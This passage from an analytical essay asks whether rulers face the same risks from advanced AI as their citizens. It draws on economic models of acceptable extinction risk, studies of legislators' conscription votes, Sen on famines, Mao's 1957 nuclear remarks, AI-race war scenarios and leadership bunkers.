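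On the other hand, benefits that are worth the same to everyone bring the risks that ruler and citizen will accept closer together. If better medicine adds 0.4 to each person's gain in the original example, the citizen's gain rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the ruler's from 0.5 to 0.9. The citizen would then accept a risk of up to 33%, and the ruler up to 47%. The ruler's acceptable odds are now less than twice the citizen's, down from five times, but only because the citizen has become much more willing to gamble.

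### Paying to reduce the risk

People who would accept some risk of extinction may still pay a lot to reduce it. In his 2025 paper, Jones starts from the fact that American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person. He then assumes that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1% and that spending could remove at most half of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output each year on reducing the risk.

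Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1%. It was zero in about a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these results, so they could appeal to a selfish ruler. Growiec and Prettner reach an even more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). In one version of their model, where the danger keeps rising over time, a benevolent planner would give up almost all consumption to avoid it.

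The ruler has at least as much reason as the citizen to want this spending. In the original example, shifting one percentage point of probability from disaster to success is worth 0.011 to the citizen and 0.015 to the ruler, because the ruler gains more from success. They should therefore easily agree on safety research that does not slow the project down. In a February 2026 talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones said that it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of American output, or about $100 billion, on safety.

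They disagree when safety means giving up the lead. Suppose that a year of testing would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, but would also give a rival a 50% chance of finishing first. To keep the example simple, assume that the rival's success would leave both ruler and citizen exactly as they are now. Testing would raise the value of the citizen's prospects from 0.88 to 0.995. It would lower the value of the ruler's from 1.2 to 1.175, so the ruler would skip the tests even though they would cut the chance of dying from 20% to 5%. (The chance falls below 10% because half the time the rival finishes first and nobody dies.)

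The economic gains may also arrive slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth depends on "weak links", the tasks that AI cannot yet do and that slow everything else. Growth can speed up greatly only after machines have taken over nearly all of these tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes a similar view of the near future. If they are right, citizens have little to gain from rushing.

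A ruler may want military power more urgently than economic growth. Jones warns that weak links may bring the dangers forward while delaying the benefits, because an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab. A ruler could use the same skill against a rival state long before AI made ordinary people much richer. The gap between the ruler's gain and the citizen's might therefore be widest in the early years.

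### Rulers who already live very well

All of these examples give the ruler the larger gain, but if the gain is only wealth, citizens probably have more to gain. Jones points out that poor people would be more willing than rich people to gamble with their lives for a much higher standard of living. Most rulers, like Kant's monarch, are already rich and would gain little from more money.

Jones's numbers can show how large the effect might be. Suppose again that each doubling of consumption is worth half as much as the one before, and compare three people who are offered unlimited wealth. For simplicity, assume none of them would get richer otherwise.

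| Current consumption | Value of life now | Value with unlimited wealth | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the American average | 5 | 7 | 28.6% |
| The American average | 6 | 7 | 14.3% |
| 100 times the average | 6.99 | 7 | 0.14% |

The highest risk that the rich ruler would accept is a hundred times smaller than the average citizen's. The difference is much smaller on the logarithmic scale, but the ruler would still accept less risk. If AI made everyone a thousand times richer, the average citizen would accept a risk of about 54% and the ruler about 39%. At risks between those two figures, citizens would want to go ahead and the ruler would hold them back.

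A ruler who is more reckless than the citizens must therefore want something other than consumption, such as power, glory or a longer life. Jackson and Morelli's idea of bias can include power and glory, but Jones's calculations do not. Extra power may lose its value as quickly as extra money does. The leader of a superpower already has a great deal of power and might risk very little for more, while the leader of a weak state that has always had to obey its neighbors might risk much more for power over them.

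## Catastrophes that rulers survive

The only disaster in the calculations so far has been extinction, which is equally bad for the ruler and the citizen. But an AI project that could kill everyone could also cause lesser disasters, and a ruler is much more likely than most people to get through those unharmed.

### A project with two dangers

Suppose that a project has a 2% chance of causing extinction and a 10% chance of causing a survivable catastrophe. The survivable catastrophe would cost the average citizen 0.4, or two-fifths of what that citizen would lose by dying. It would cost the ruler only 0.05, because the ruler has guards, doctors and plenty of food. (Like the earlier figures, these are only illustrations.) To find each person's expected loss, we multiply the probability of each disaster by its cost and add the results:

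Citizen: 0.02 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.06

Ruler: 0.02 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.025

The ruler is as exposed to extinction as anyone, but the ruler's expected loss is still less than half the citizen's.

This is enough to make them disagree even if success is worth the same to both. Suppose success, which has the remaining 88% chance, would add 0.05 to each person's life. The expected gain is then 0.044, which is more than the ruler's expected loss but less than the citizen's, so the ruler would go ahead and the citizen would refuse. The ruler's political bias is 2.4, because the ruler gets the same gain for a much smaller loss. If the ruler also gained five times as much as the citizen, as in the earlier example, the bias would be 12.

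The size of the gap depends on the mix of dangers:

| Chance of extinction | Chance of survivable catastrophe | Citizen's expected loss | Ruler's expected loss | Citizen's loss divided by ruler's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.105 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.06 | 0.025 | 2.4 |
| 2% | 30% | 0.14 | 0.035 | 4 |
| 0% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.005 | 8 |

The argument that rulers share our danger is therefore strongest for people who think AI will either go well or kill everyone. Someone who thinks smaller disasters are much more likely than extinction should find it much less reassuring.

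The ruler and the citizen would also disagree about which safety measures to prioritize. In the original example, extinction makes up 80% of the ruler's expected loss but only a third of the citizen's. Suppose engineers had time to halve only one of the two risks. Halving the risk of extinction would reduce each person's expected loss by 0.01. Halving the risk of the survivable catastrophe would reduce the citizen's expected loss by 0.02 and the ruler's by 0.0025. The citizen would therefore want the engineers to work on the survivable catastrophe, while the ruler would tell them to work on preventing extinction.

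A ruler might even make citizens worse off in the name of safety. Suppose a change to the project would remove the risk of extinction but double the risk of the survivable catastrophe to 20%. The ruler's expected loss would fall from 0.025 to 0.01, while the citizen's would rise from 0.06 to 0.08. Making an AI system completely obedient to the ruler might be such a change, because the ruler could then more easily use it against the population.

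The figure of 0.05 applies to a selfish ruler who stays in charge. A ruler who cared about the citizens, or who expected a disaster to end their rule, would have more to lose.

### Legislators with sons

All of this assumes that leaders are more careful when they have something of their own at risk. The best evidence for this comes from the United States Congress. In *No Kin in the Game* (2023), McGuirk, Hilger and Miller studied votes on conscription during the two world wars, the Korean War and the Vietnam War. Conscription could send a legislator's 22-year-old son to fight, but not a daughter of the same age. Since a child's sex is a matter of chance, legislators with sons and those with daughters should otherwise have voted alike.

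McGuirk and colleagues found 248 votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974. They relied mostly on newspaper reports from the time to work out which side of each vote favored the draft, which was sometimes difficult. For example, isolationists supported a 1917 amendment that authorized the president to conscript 500,000 men if too few volunteered within 90 days, because the original bill did not call for volunteers at all. The researchers could assign a clear direction to 140 votes, cast by 2,287 legislators who had 5,737 children in total.

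They analyzed 37 of these votes separately because those votes changed the draft ages. Raising the upper limit from 30 to 35 endangers a man of 32, but it may help a man of 22 because the army has more people to choose from.

The main comparison covered legislators with at least one child of draft age. It was limited to legislators who had the same number of children and the same number of sons and were voting on the same measure, so the general effect of raising boys could not explain the result. Legislators with draft-age sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription than those with draft-age daughters. Average support was 58%, so this is a drop of about an eighth to a fifth.

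The effect also showed up at the upper age limit. Legislators whose sons were just too old for the draft were 18.8 percentage points more likely to support conscription than those whose sons were just young enough. Support did not jump significantly among legislators whose only daughter passed the same age. When the researchers followed the same legislators as their children grew into and out of the draft ages, having a draft-age son again lowered support, by 6 to 11 points.

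Legislators seem to have cast these votes to protect their own sons rather than out of concern for everybody's sons. The average legislator was 12.7 percentage points more likely to support conscription one year after their youngest son aged out of the draft than one year before. If having a son at risk had turned legislators against conscription by teaching them what war was like for soldiers, they should have kept opposing it after their own sons were safe. Legislators with draft-age sons were also no less likely to side with well-known hawks on measures unrelated to the draft.

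McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man who registered for the draft had only about a 0.2% chance of dying in battle. Legislators also had to consider injuries and the favors they might need to keep a son at home, but it's still striking that such a small risk changed so many votes. If a ruler responded as strongly to a 2% chance that everyone would die, the effect on AI policy could be large.

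Earlier drafts gave different figures. The Intercept (2017) reported from a 2017 draft that legislators with draft-age sons were 10 to 17 percent less likely to take hawkish votes, based on 249 votes and 3,963 members of Congress. The estimate of 7 to 11 percentage points comes from the version published in the Journal of Political Economy and replaces the earlier figures.

If anything, the published estimate may be too low, because some of the legislators with daughters probably had sons-in-law who could be drafted.

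The study also found that legislators with draft-age sons were significantly less likely to win reelection during the First World War, when conscription was popular. Having a son at risk apparently made them more cautious than their voters wanted, so exposure to a risk does not always make leaders act as citizens wish. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, a leader like this may have a political bias below 1. A ruler could similarly hold back from an AI project that most citizens were willing to risk.

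The votes show how leaders respond when they are safe and others are not. A ruler who expects to survive a catastrophe is in the same position as the legislators with daughters. The votes do not directly show how leaders would respond to a risk of extinction. The method depends on a comparison group of leaders whose children are safe, and extinction would kill the daughters as well as the sons.

Everyone in Congress also knew that young men died in wars, whereas AI has never caused an extinction. A member of Congress casts one vote among many, while a ruler's decision can be final. Such a ruler might respond more strongly to the danger, or might be a different sort of person. Even among exposed members of Congress, about half of the votes were still for conscription, if we subtract 7 to 11 points from the average of 58%.

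Benzell and Cooke, cited by McGuirk and colleagues, found that family ties between monarchs contributed to the decline of war in Europe. A king who attacked his cousin had relatives on both sides, but he may also have found it easier to negotiate with family.

### Rulers in a famine

Some members of Congress had sons at risk in a war, but rulers hardly ever go hungry in a famine. The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that famines kill millions of people but do not kill rulers. He argued that governments are therefore slow to prevent famines unless they suffer for them in some other way.

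Ministers in a democracy have to face voters and newspapers, so even if they eat well during a famine, they can lose an election because other people starved. Sen claimed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He mainly compared India with China. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, but India had no famine on that scale after independence. In China, close to 30 million people died in the famine of 1958 to 1961, by the figure Sen used, and the government continued for three years with the policies that had caused it.

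Sen also argued that famines are usually easy to prevent. They rarely affect more than a tenth of the population, and a government can often stop one by paying people for public work so that they can afford food. The Chinese government could have saved its citizens without sacrificing very much, but its leaders were not starving themselves.

Critics have questioned how general the rule is. In 2002, for instance, people starved in Malawi under an elected government. Sen himself accepted that elections do much less to reduce ordinary malnutrition, which has remained common in India. Children who are always slightly underfed don't make headlines the way a sudden famine does.

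If Sen is broadly right, a ruler who is safe from a disaster may still try hard to prevent it, so long as citizens can punish failure. But this works for famines partly because they usually develop over months, so journalists can report the first deaths and the government can send food before most of the victims die. An AI disaster might do most of its damage within days, and voters could punish the ruler only afterward.

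### Mao and the other half

In November 1957, shortly before the policies that led to China's famine, Mao Zedong spoke to a conference of communist parties in Moscow about how many people might die in a nuclear war, which would have been far worse than the famine. According to the *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong’s Speech* (1957), he began with a third of the world's 2.7 billion people and said that even this estimate was probably too low. He called the prospect very scary, then said that "it would not be that bad even if it were a half".

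Mao gave two reasons. The first was that the communist countries' enemies would have imposed the war on them. The second was that, although half of humanity would die, the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone, and the whole world would be socialist. He said the population would recover within fifty or a hundred years.

Mao said that he had argued with Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, about how many people a nuclear war would kill. The version that Mao later edited, *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives* (1957), gives a fuller account of the disagreement but calls Nehru only a "foreign statesman." In that account, Nehru believed that nuclear war would annihilate all of mankind, while Mao believed that half might live. Mao's argument fails if Nehru was right, because nobody would be left to be socialist.

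The edited version is milder in other ways. It omits the statement that losing half of humanity would not be that bad, and it describes the deaths of half of mankind as something that might happen "if the worst came to the worst". Mao also added that China had not finished building up its economy and desired peace. Both versions say that the communist countries should try to secure fifteen years of peace.

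Critics of the Chinese party later used the remark against it in its quarrel with the Soviet party. The Encyclopedia of Anti-Revisionism On-Line preserves an exchange in which one such critic told communists in New Zealand that Mao had seen nothing terrible in the death of half of mankind if it buried imperialism. The critic asked who would build a wonderful future in New Zealand if its whole population were in that half. A New Zealand communist replied that the Chinese had never made that statement, and that his party knew what Mao had actually said.

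China also publicly rejected a related accusation. The Press' *Chou Says Most Want Revolution* (1963) reports that China demanded to know where and when it had ever advocated starting a nuclear war to build a higher civilization "on the corpses of hundreds of millions of people".

The Chinese had a good case on that point. Mao does not propose starting a war in either version. Most of the passage about the international situation lists ten reasons why the communist countries were already stronger than the West, and he seems to have been trying to persuade his audience not to be intimidated. China had no nuclear weapons of its own, only grenades, as he put it, while the Soviet Union had the bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *Mao on the Bomb* (2014) describes his dismissal of nuclear weapons as the response of a leader who faced nuclear threats and could not match his enemies in planes, tanks or ships.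 China Books Review points out that Stalin had also played down the bomb, saying that it was meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war.

Still, the New Zealander's denial was too strong. The unedited translation is fairly close to what the critic described, and Mao evidently thought the wording needed softening. The most reasonable reading is that he was partly bluffing and wanted to avoid a war for the time being, but did think a nuclear war would leave enough people alive for his cause to win.

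He did not say whether he expected to survive. If the bombs had killed people at random, he would have had a 50% chance of dying. Even this would make a ruler more willing to gamble than a risk of extinction would, because it gives L = 0.5, and by the odds formula, halving the loss doubles the acceptable odds. Political leaders could also expect better protection than most people.

Mao's argument also suggests that a ruler may accept a catastrophe even if he would not survive it. Mao said that socialism would survive. Like Mishan's starving man, a ruler who cares most about a cause, a nation or a dynasty may be willing to die if it will outlast him. He may even accept a disaster that kills half of humanity if he thinks the enemy will suffer more.

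### Which AI disasters would reach a ruler

AI could cause disasters short of extinction in several ways, and a ruler could escape some of these disasters much more easily than others. The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, is a useful guide to how seriously experts take these risks. More than 100 experts worked on it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

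An engineered pandemic would probably come closest to threatening ruler and citizen alike. Rulers meet a lot of people, and even an ordinary pandemic can infect them. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, went into intensive care with COVID-19 in April 2020. Donald Trump caught the disease that October and received an experimental antibody treatment that was not generally available, which shows that a leader may get better care than other people do.

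With a much deadlier disease, a ruler could shut himself away early and take the first doses of any vaccine. He would still need guards, cooks and technicians, and any of them might bring the infection in. His children and friends would need protection too. We might guess that such a pandemic would harm a ruler a third or half as much as a citizen, rather than the eighth assumed in the example above.

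The gap would be larger if the ruler's own state had made the disease. A government that used AI to design a biological weapon could develop a vaccine at the same time and give it to its leaders and soldiers first. Its citizens might have to wait, and people in other countries might get none. The ruler's main risk would then be that the vaccine didn't work.

Bengio's panel takes the biological danger seriously but is unsure how large it is. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The panel said it was hard to judge how far practical obstacles, such as getting the materials, would still stop someone who had the instructions. Some isolated communities would probably survive even the worse cases that Vermeer's team considered, so an engineered pandemic could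 kill most citizens and still spare a ruler who hid in time.

A ruler could more easily escape the effects of an infrastructure failure, at least at first. Suppose an AI system, or people using one, cut off electricity across a country for a month. Pumps would stop delivering water, shops could not take card payments or keep food cold, and hospitals would run short of fuel for their generators. People who need dialysis or refrigerated medicine would be among the first to die. A ruler would presumably have a generator, a store of food and a doctor in the building.

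Here a ruler's personal risk depends a lot on how long the failure lasts. A week may do the ruler little harm, but after a year the government might be unable to collect taxes or pay its soldiers, who could then become a danger to the ruler. A ruler who thinks only about short failures will therefore underestimate the risk.

Attackers' present behavior gives clearer evidence for a cyberattack that shuts down a country's power for a month than for the other disasters considered here. Bengio's panel reported that criminals and groups linked to states were already using AI in cyberattacks, but it did not know whether AI would end up helping attackers or defenders more. Stealing data from a company is also very different from shutting down a country's power, so these attacks are better evidence that people will try to cause damage than that they could cause damage on this scale.

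A ruler might lose nothing, or even gain, from a mass loss of income among citizens. If AI systems did most jobs more cheaply than people, many citizens would lose their wages, and with them much of their security and bargaining power. But the owners of the systems would become richer, and a ruler who controlled the systems or taxed their owners could share in the profits.

Unlike an engineered pandemic or a blackout, mass unemployment could happen even if the project succeeds, because a system could put millions of people out of work by doing exactly what its makers wanted. Suppose the project in the first example succeeds, and each citizen gains 0.05 from better medicine and cheaper goods but loses 0.2 through unemployment. Each citizen would be worse off by 0.15, even though the ruler would count the project as a success. The citizen would therefore refuse the project even if it carried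 no risk of extinction or any other catastrophe, while the ruler would have the same reasons to go ahead as before.

It is much less certain that anything like this will happen. Bengio's panel said economists disagree about how far new jobs will replace those AI takes over. Early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, but it did show signs of weaker demand for people starting out in some of the occupations most open to automation, such as writing.

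If wages fall, they may fall gradually, one occupation at a time. This would give governments more time to respond than a pandemic would, but Sen's comparison between famine and ordinary malnutrition suggests governments might not use the time well. A ruler who would act at once if a tenth of the workforce lost their jobs in a single month might do very little if the same losses were spread over ten years.

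## Shelters and global war

Governments have worked harder to help their leaders survive nuclear war than any other catastrophe, and a race to build advanced AI could make nuclear war more likely. If leaders' bunkers would work, a ruler could take risks with war that would be much more dangerous for everyone else than for the ruler.

### How a race over AI could lead to war

A state that expects to lose the AI race may be tempted to attack while it still can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that states have started preventive wars in the past when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. The obvious targets would be the data centers where the rival trains and runs its AI systems.

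The attacker might not expect a global war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) suggests that a rival of the United States might hope to destroy enough American equipment to remove the American lead while keeping the war limited. The rival might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield.

Some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call their version "mutually assured AI malfunction". *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as a counterpart to nuclear deterrence, in which any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would face sabotage by its rivals. This could restrain a ruler who believes the threat. But if a ruler goes ahead anyway, rival states must either back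 down or carry out the sabotage and risk retaliation.

There are good reasons to doubt that any of this would happen. Rulers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and sabotage may not work. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's research that seems harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a ruler might do so again if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

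In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low. They thought a state was more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The leader who is ahead may therefore be more dangerous than the leader who is behind.

AI could also make war more likely by frightening nuclear powers. If a state thought its rival's AI could find its submarines and mobile missiles, it might fear losing them in a surprise attack and fire first in a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such attempts, but Rendall and colleagues note that the fear could be dangerous even if mistaken.

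Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should put avoiding a strategic disaster ahead of winning the race. Among other measures, they recommend making the AI industry more resilient. Resilience might also make attacks on the industry less tempting, since sabotage is less useful against a project that can recover quickly.

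A war of this kind could happen without any AI system disobeying its makers, and it probably would not kill everyone. Vermeer's team thought that even launching all the world's nuclear weapons would most likely leave survivors. Rulers have made expensive plans to survive such a war.

### What the superpowers built

The White House got its first bomb shelter during the Second World War, when the builders of the East Wing put one under it for Franklin Roosevelt. KIOS's *Trump's ballroom fight sheds new light on an underground White House bunker* (2026) describes thick concrete walls, a steel-sheathed ceiling and a small presidential bedroom and bath.

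During the Cold War, the American government added much larger sites outside Washington. Military commanders had Raven Rock, inside a mountain in Pennsylvania, and civilian officials had Mount Weather in Virginia. Congress had a bunker with about 1,100 beds under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia. The bunker stayed secret until The Washington Post exposed it in 1992.

American officials had little faith in this system. In an August 1980 memo to President Jimmy Carter, *The Carter Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine*, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski (1980) wrote that reports to Kennedy in 1962 and Nixon in 1970 had both found the system vulnerable. He doubted that the United States could survive a well-planned attack on its command system, pass authority to a third or fourth successor if necessary, and retaliate in a coordinated way. Carter had signed Presidential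 Directive 58 that June to create a new system that could keep the presidency working under repeated nuclear attack.

American analysts thought Soviet leaders were better protected. The best public account is the CIA's *Soviet Wartime Management* (1983), a declassified memorandum that the Defense Intelligence Agency drafted with help from several other agencies. The analysts counted 179,000 officials who would run the country in a nuclear war, or about 1 in 1,500 of the Soviet population. Only 17,000 worked at the national level, while 71,000 ran cities and city districts and 60,000 were civil defense staff.

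The analysts believed that a large percentage of these leaders would probably survive a large American nuclear attack, even with only a few hours' warning. Most would have left the cities by then for sites in the countryside. The most senior leaders had underground complexes at Sharapovo and Chekhov, near Moscow, which the analysts had recently concluded were deeper, harder and much less vulnerable than they had thought.

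These estimates depended heavily on secrecy. Most Soviet leadership sites, apart from the deepest, would have been vulnerable if the Americans had found and attacked them, though destroying a hardened bunker would usually have taken several accurate, high-yield weapons. The analysts estimated that the relocation sites alone would have cost $28 billion to $56 billion to build in the United States, excluding staff and communications. The Soviet government clearly took its leaders' survival seriously, but this does not show how safe they felt.

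Governments are still building shelters for their leaders. The Trump administration demolished the East Wing in October 2025 to make room for a ballroom, and the military is building a complex underneath. Trump said in March 2026 that the work included bomb shelters, a hospital, secure air-handling and defenses against biological attack. The Associated Press' *Supreme Court lets White House continue construction on Trump's $400 million ballroom* gives August 2028 as the planned completion date. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called it "tactically flawed" to rely on evacuating the president during an attack, according to The Western Journal's *How the New White House Ballroom Would Change the President's Plans*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

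A better bunker may already exist nearby. Former officials reportedly told The Washington Post that the government finished one 60 feet below street level during Barack Obama's presidency. It has its own air system and a month's supply of food, according to Ranked News' *White House secret bunker undermines Trump’s security case for $600m ballroom* (2026), a secondhand summary.

Much less is public about China and Russia. The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that China was building a huge military command center southwest of Beijing, and that American intelligence officials expected its bunkers to protect Chinese leaders in a nuclear war. China has not confirmed this. American reporters described a vast underground project at Yamantau, a mountain in Russia's Urals, as early as 1996, but Russian officials have given conflicting accounts of its purpose.

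### Presidential Directive 59

American planners did not want Soviet leaders to feel safe in their bunkers. On July 25, 1980, President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), a top secret order on how the United States would use nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) presents a nearly complete text. The first American response to a Soviet attack would mainly hit "military and control targets", including nuclear forces, armies on the move and command posts. Planners also had to prepare strikes on the Soviet system of political control, and a president could order these strikes promptly or hold them back until later in the war.

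Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, explained the reasoning in his January 1981 annual report to Congress, writing that Soviet leaders valued the survival of their regime and its means of control at least as highly as they valued the general population, except perhaps in an all-out nuclear war. If he was right, a threat to kill Soviet citizens might not deter the leaders who would decide whether to fight. The planners therefore wanted to threaten something those leaders valued.

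At a meeting in April 1979, Brown disagreed with Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, who both said that the threat to the Soviet population was what really deterred Moscow. Brzezinski helped create PD-59, so even its supporters disagreed about what Soviet rulers feared.

Marshall Shulman, the State Department's top adviser on Soviet affairs, had more basic doubts. Neither he nor the new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, had seen the directive before Muskie read about it in the newspapers. The planners had concluded, partly from Soviet military writing, that Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war. Shulman replied that Soviet analysts who read American military writing could easily reach the same conclusion about the United States. He also thought that threatening Soviet leaders and their command posts would make them feel more vulnerable and the nuclear balance less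 stable.

Leaders who expect to die in the first few minutes of a war have a reason to fire before they lose the chance. PD-59 included a plan for launching American missiles on warning of an attack, although members of Brzezinski's staff considered this very dangerous.

Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left to end a war if American weapons had destroyed the Soviet command centers. This is a serious problem for any plan to threaten a ruler's life, because killing the ruler ends the threat's restraining effect and removes the person who could negotiate a ceasefire. The option to hold back strikes on political control partly addressed this, but command posts were still among the first targets. Herbert Scoville, a former government official, worried that less terrifying ways of using nuclear weapons would make leaders more willing to use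 them.

Later evidence mostly supports Shulman. According to the National Security Archive, post-Cold War studies found that Soviet leaders knew neither side could win a nuclear war. The Soviet military had "no working definition of victory" and little confidence that the country would survive. Soviet leaders therefore seem to have been more cautious than the planners feared, even before PD-59.

But those studies do not settle what Soviet leaders thought about their own survival. A general secretary could expect the Soviet Union to collapse and still expect to survive in the bunker under Sharapovo. The CIA memorandum mentions the possibility that Soviet leaders believed their deep bunkers would save them, but acknowledges that the implications of such a belief had not yet been assessed.

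### Whether shelters make leaders bolder

Some Americans in the 1970s and 1980s saw Soviet civil defense as evidence that Moscow was willing to fight a nuclear war. Civil defense covers shelters, evacuation and other measures to protect civilians. The historian Richard Pipes made a well-known version of this argument in 1977. CIA analysts disagreed the following year. They did not think the existing program would embolden Soviet leaders to accept a higher risk of nuclear attack, because those leaders could not be confident it would work.

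The 1983 memorandum describes another benefit a leader could gain from preparing for war. Soviet strategists believed that the better prepared their country was, the more hesitant its enemies would be to oppose its political and military actions. A ruler can therefore benefit from a bunker without wanting a war, because a rival who has no bunker may back down first.

On the other hand, a ruler without a good bunker may be dangerous too. If Brzezinski was right about the American command system, a president who received warning of an attack might have had only minutes to retaliate, so a false alarm could have started a war. A president who can survive the first attack has time to check whether the warning is real, and an enemy who cannot kill the president has less to gain from striking first. In Ehrlich and Becker's terms, a bunker is self-insurance for the president, but it may also be self-protection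 for everyone else if it makes war less likely.

Bunkers might therefore reduce the danger of panic but make deliberate gambles more attractive. The size of the second effect depends on what a ruler would have left after the war.

Suppose a ruler is thinking about attacking a rival's AI project. If the attack succeeds, it will add 0.3 to the value of the ruler's life. If it fails, it will cause a nuclear war, in which the ruler has an 80% chance of dying without a bunker and a 20% chance with one. The table shows the highest risk of war the ruler would accept.

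| Value of life for a ruler who survives | Acceptable risk without a bunker | Acceptable risk with a bunker |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of its value before the war | 27% | 52% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 10% | 23% | 25% |

In the middle row, a ruler with a bunker has a 20% chance of losing everything and an 80% chance of losing half, so the expected loss is 0.6. The ruler will accept odds of war of 0.3 to 0.6, or 1 to 2, which is a 33% risk. The bunker almost doubles the risk that the ruler will accept if life after the war would be nearly as good as before, but it makes hardly any difference if life would be terrible.

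No evidence about rulers is as good as the evidence about legislators and their sons. Every leader of a major nuclear power has had some kind of bunker, and no world war has happened since they started building them. It would be very hard to tell from this record whether bunkers made leaders bolder.

### Shelters for everyone

Switzerland, by contrast, has aimed since the 1960s to provide a shelter place for every resident, often in the basement of an apartment building. It now has about nine million places, roughly enough for the whole population. The Soviet Union also had shelters and evacuation plans for ordinary citizens, but it gave its leaders far better protection.

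Shelters for everyone reduce the gap between ruler and citizen. In the top row of the table, a ruler with a bunker would lose 0.28 on average in a war, while a citizen without one would lose 0.82. If both stood to gain the same amount, the ruler's political bias would be about 2.9. Giving the citizen an equally good shelter would lower it to 1.

But shelters would make the citizen more willing to take the same gamble without making the ruler any more careful. A nuclear-armed state that sheltered its whole population might also frighten its rivals, who could suspect it was preparing to attack. Switzerland has no nuclear weapons, so its shelters do not raise this suspicion, and we cannot learn much from them about how a superpower would behave if its citizens felt safe.

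Switzerland's nine million shelter places do not guarantee that nine million people would survive. One of the largest Swiss shelters, in a motorway tunnel at Lucerne, had room for 20,000 people, but during an exercise in 1987 one of its huge doors would not close properly. Imperfect civil defense can still save many lives. Brzezinski told Carter that even partly dispersing the Soviet population might mean tens of millions more initial survivors.

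### What a surviving ruler would still have

The official survival estimates mostly cover the attack itself, but a ruler also has to think about the months and years after it, and about the people who did not get into the bunker.

Tip O'Neill, a former speaker of the House, told The Washington Post that he lost interest in the Greenbrier bunker when he learned that his wife could not come with him. Presidents may be able to shelter their spouses. Laura Bush took shelter under the White House on September 11, 2001, while her husband was in Florida. But a ruler's adult children, grandchildren and friends may live all over the country, and a few hours' warning might not be enough to collect them.

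The state might not need its old ruler to survive. Plans for continuity of government protect the office first, and the person holding it only when that is useful. If an attack temporarily cut off the national leadership, the analysts expected the Soviet Union's 16 military districts to have the means, and probably the authority, to operate on their own. A general secretary who came out of his bunker after several weeks could have found military commanders governing the country. In the United States, Brzezinski similarly wanted a system that could pass power to a third or fourth successor, which would help the presidency survive the president's death.

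Rulers would find it harder to ensure that officials still obey them after a war. The Soviet authorities expected an attack to damage their communications, so they buried cables, built reserve telephone exchanges and planned repairs. They also had Communist Party officials at every level who could replace the dead. The CIA memorandum describes the centralized and authoritarian Soviet system as well suited to running a country after a nuclear war. This may be true for the first few weeks, when people need orders about food and medical care, but it is less likely once officials realize that Moscow can no longer pay, feed or punish them.

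Food would be the biggest problem. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could die of hunger after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. A month's food in a bunker would run out soon after the famine began. Rulers could seize whatever food was left, but they would need the help of soldiers whose own families were hungry.

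Much of this reasoning applies only to a very large war. If a fight over AI stayed limited to a few data centers and military bases, the ruler's family, government and army might survive almost untouched, while thousands of citizens could die. The ruler's position would resemble the top row of the table, where the bunker makes the greatest difference. Rulers cannot come close to fully protecting themselves against an all-out nuclear war, but they can protect themselves quite well against a limited one. The danger is that they will start a limited war and be unable to keep it limited.

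### Bunkers for technology executives

Some technology executives, though not rulers in the sense used here, make decisions about advanced AI and can afford their own shelters. In 2017, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, told The New Yorker that he guessed more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought "apocalypse insurance", such as a hideaway in another country.

The facts about individuals are less dramatic:

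- Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has an underground shelter on his estate in Hawaii. Wired reported in 2023 that the plans showed about 5,000 square feet, with its own energy and food supplies. Zuckerberg later confirmed that there was a shelter but compared it to a basement.
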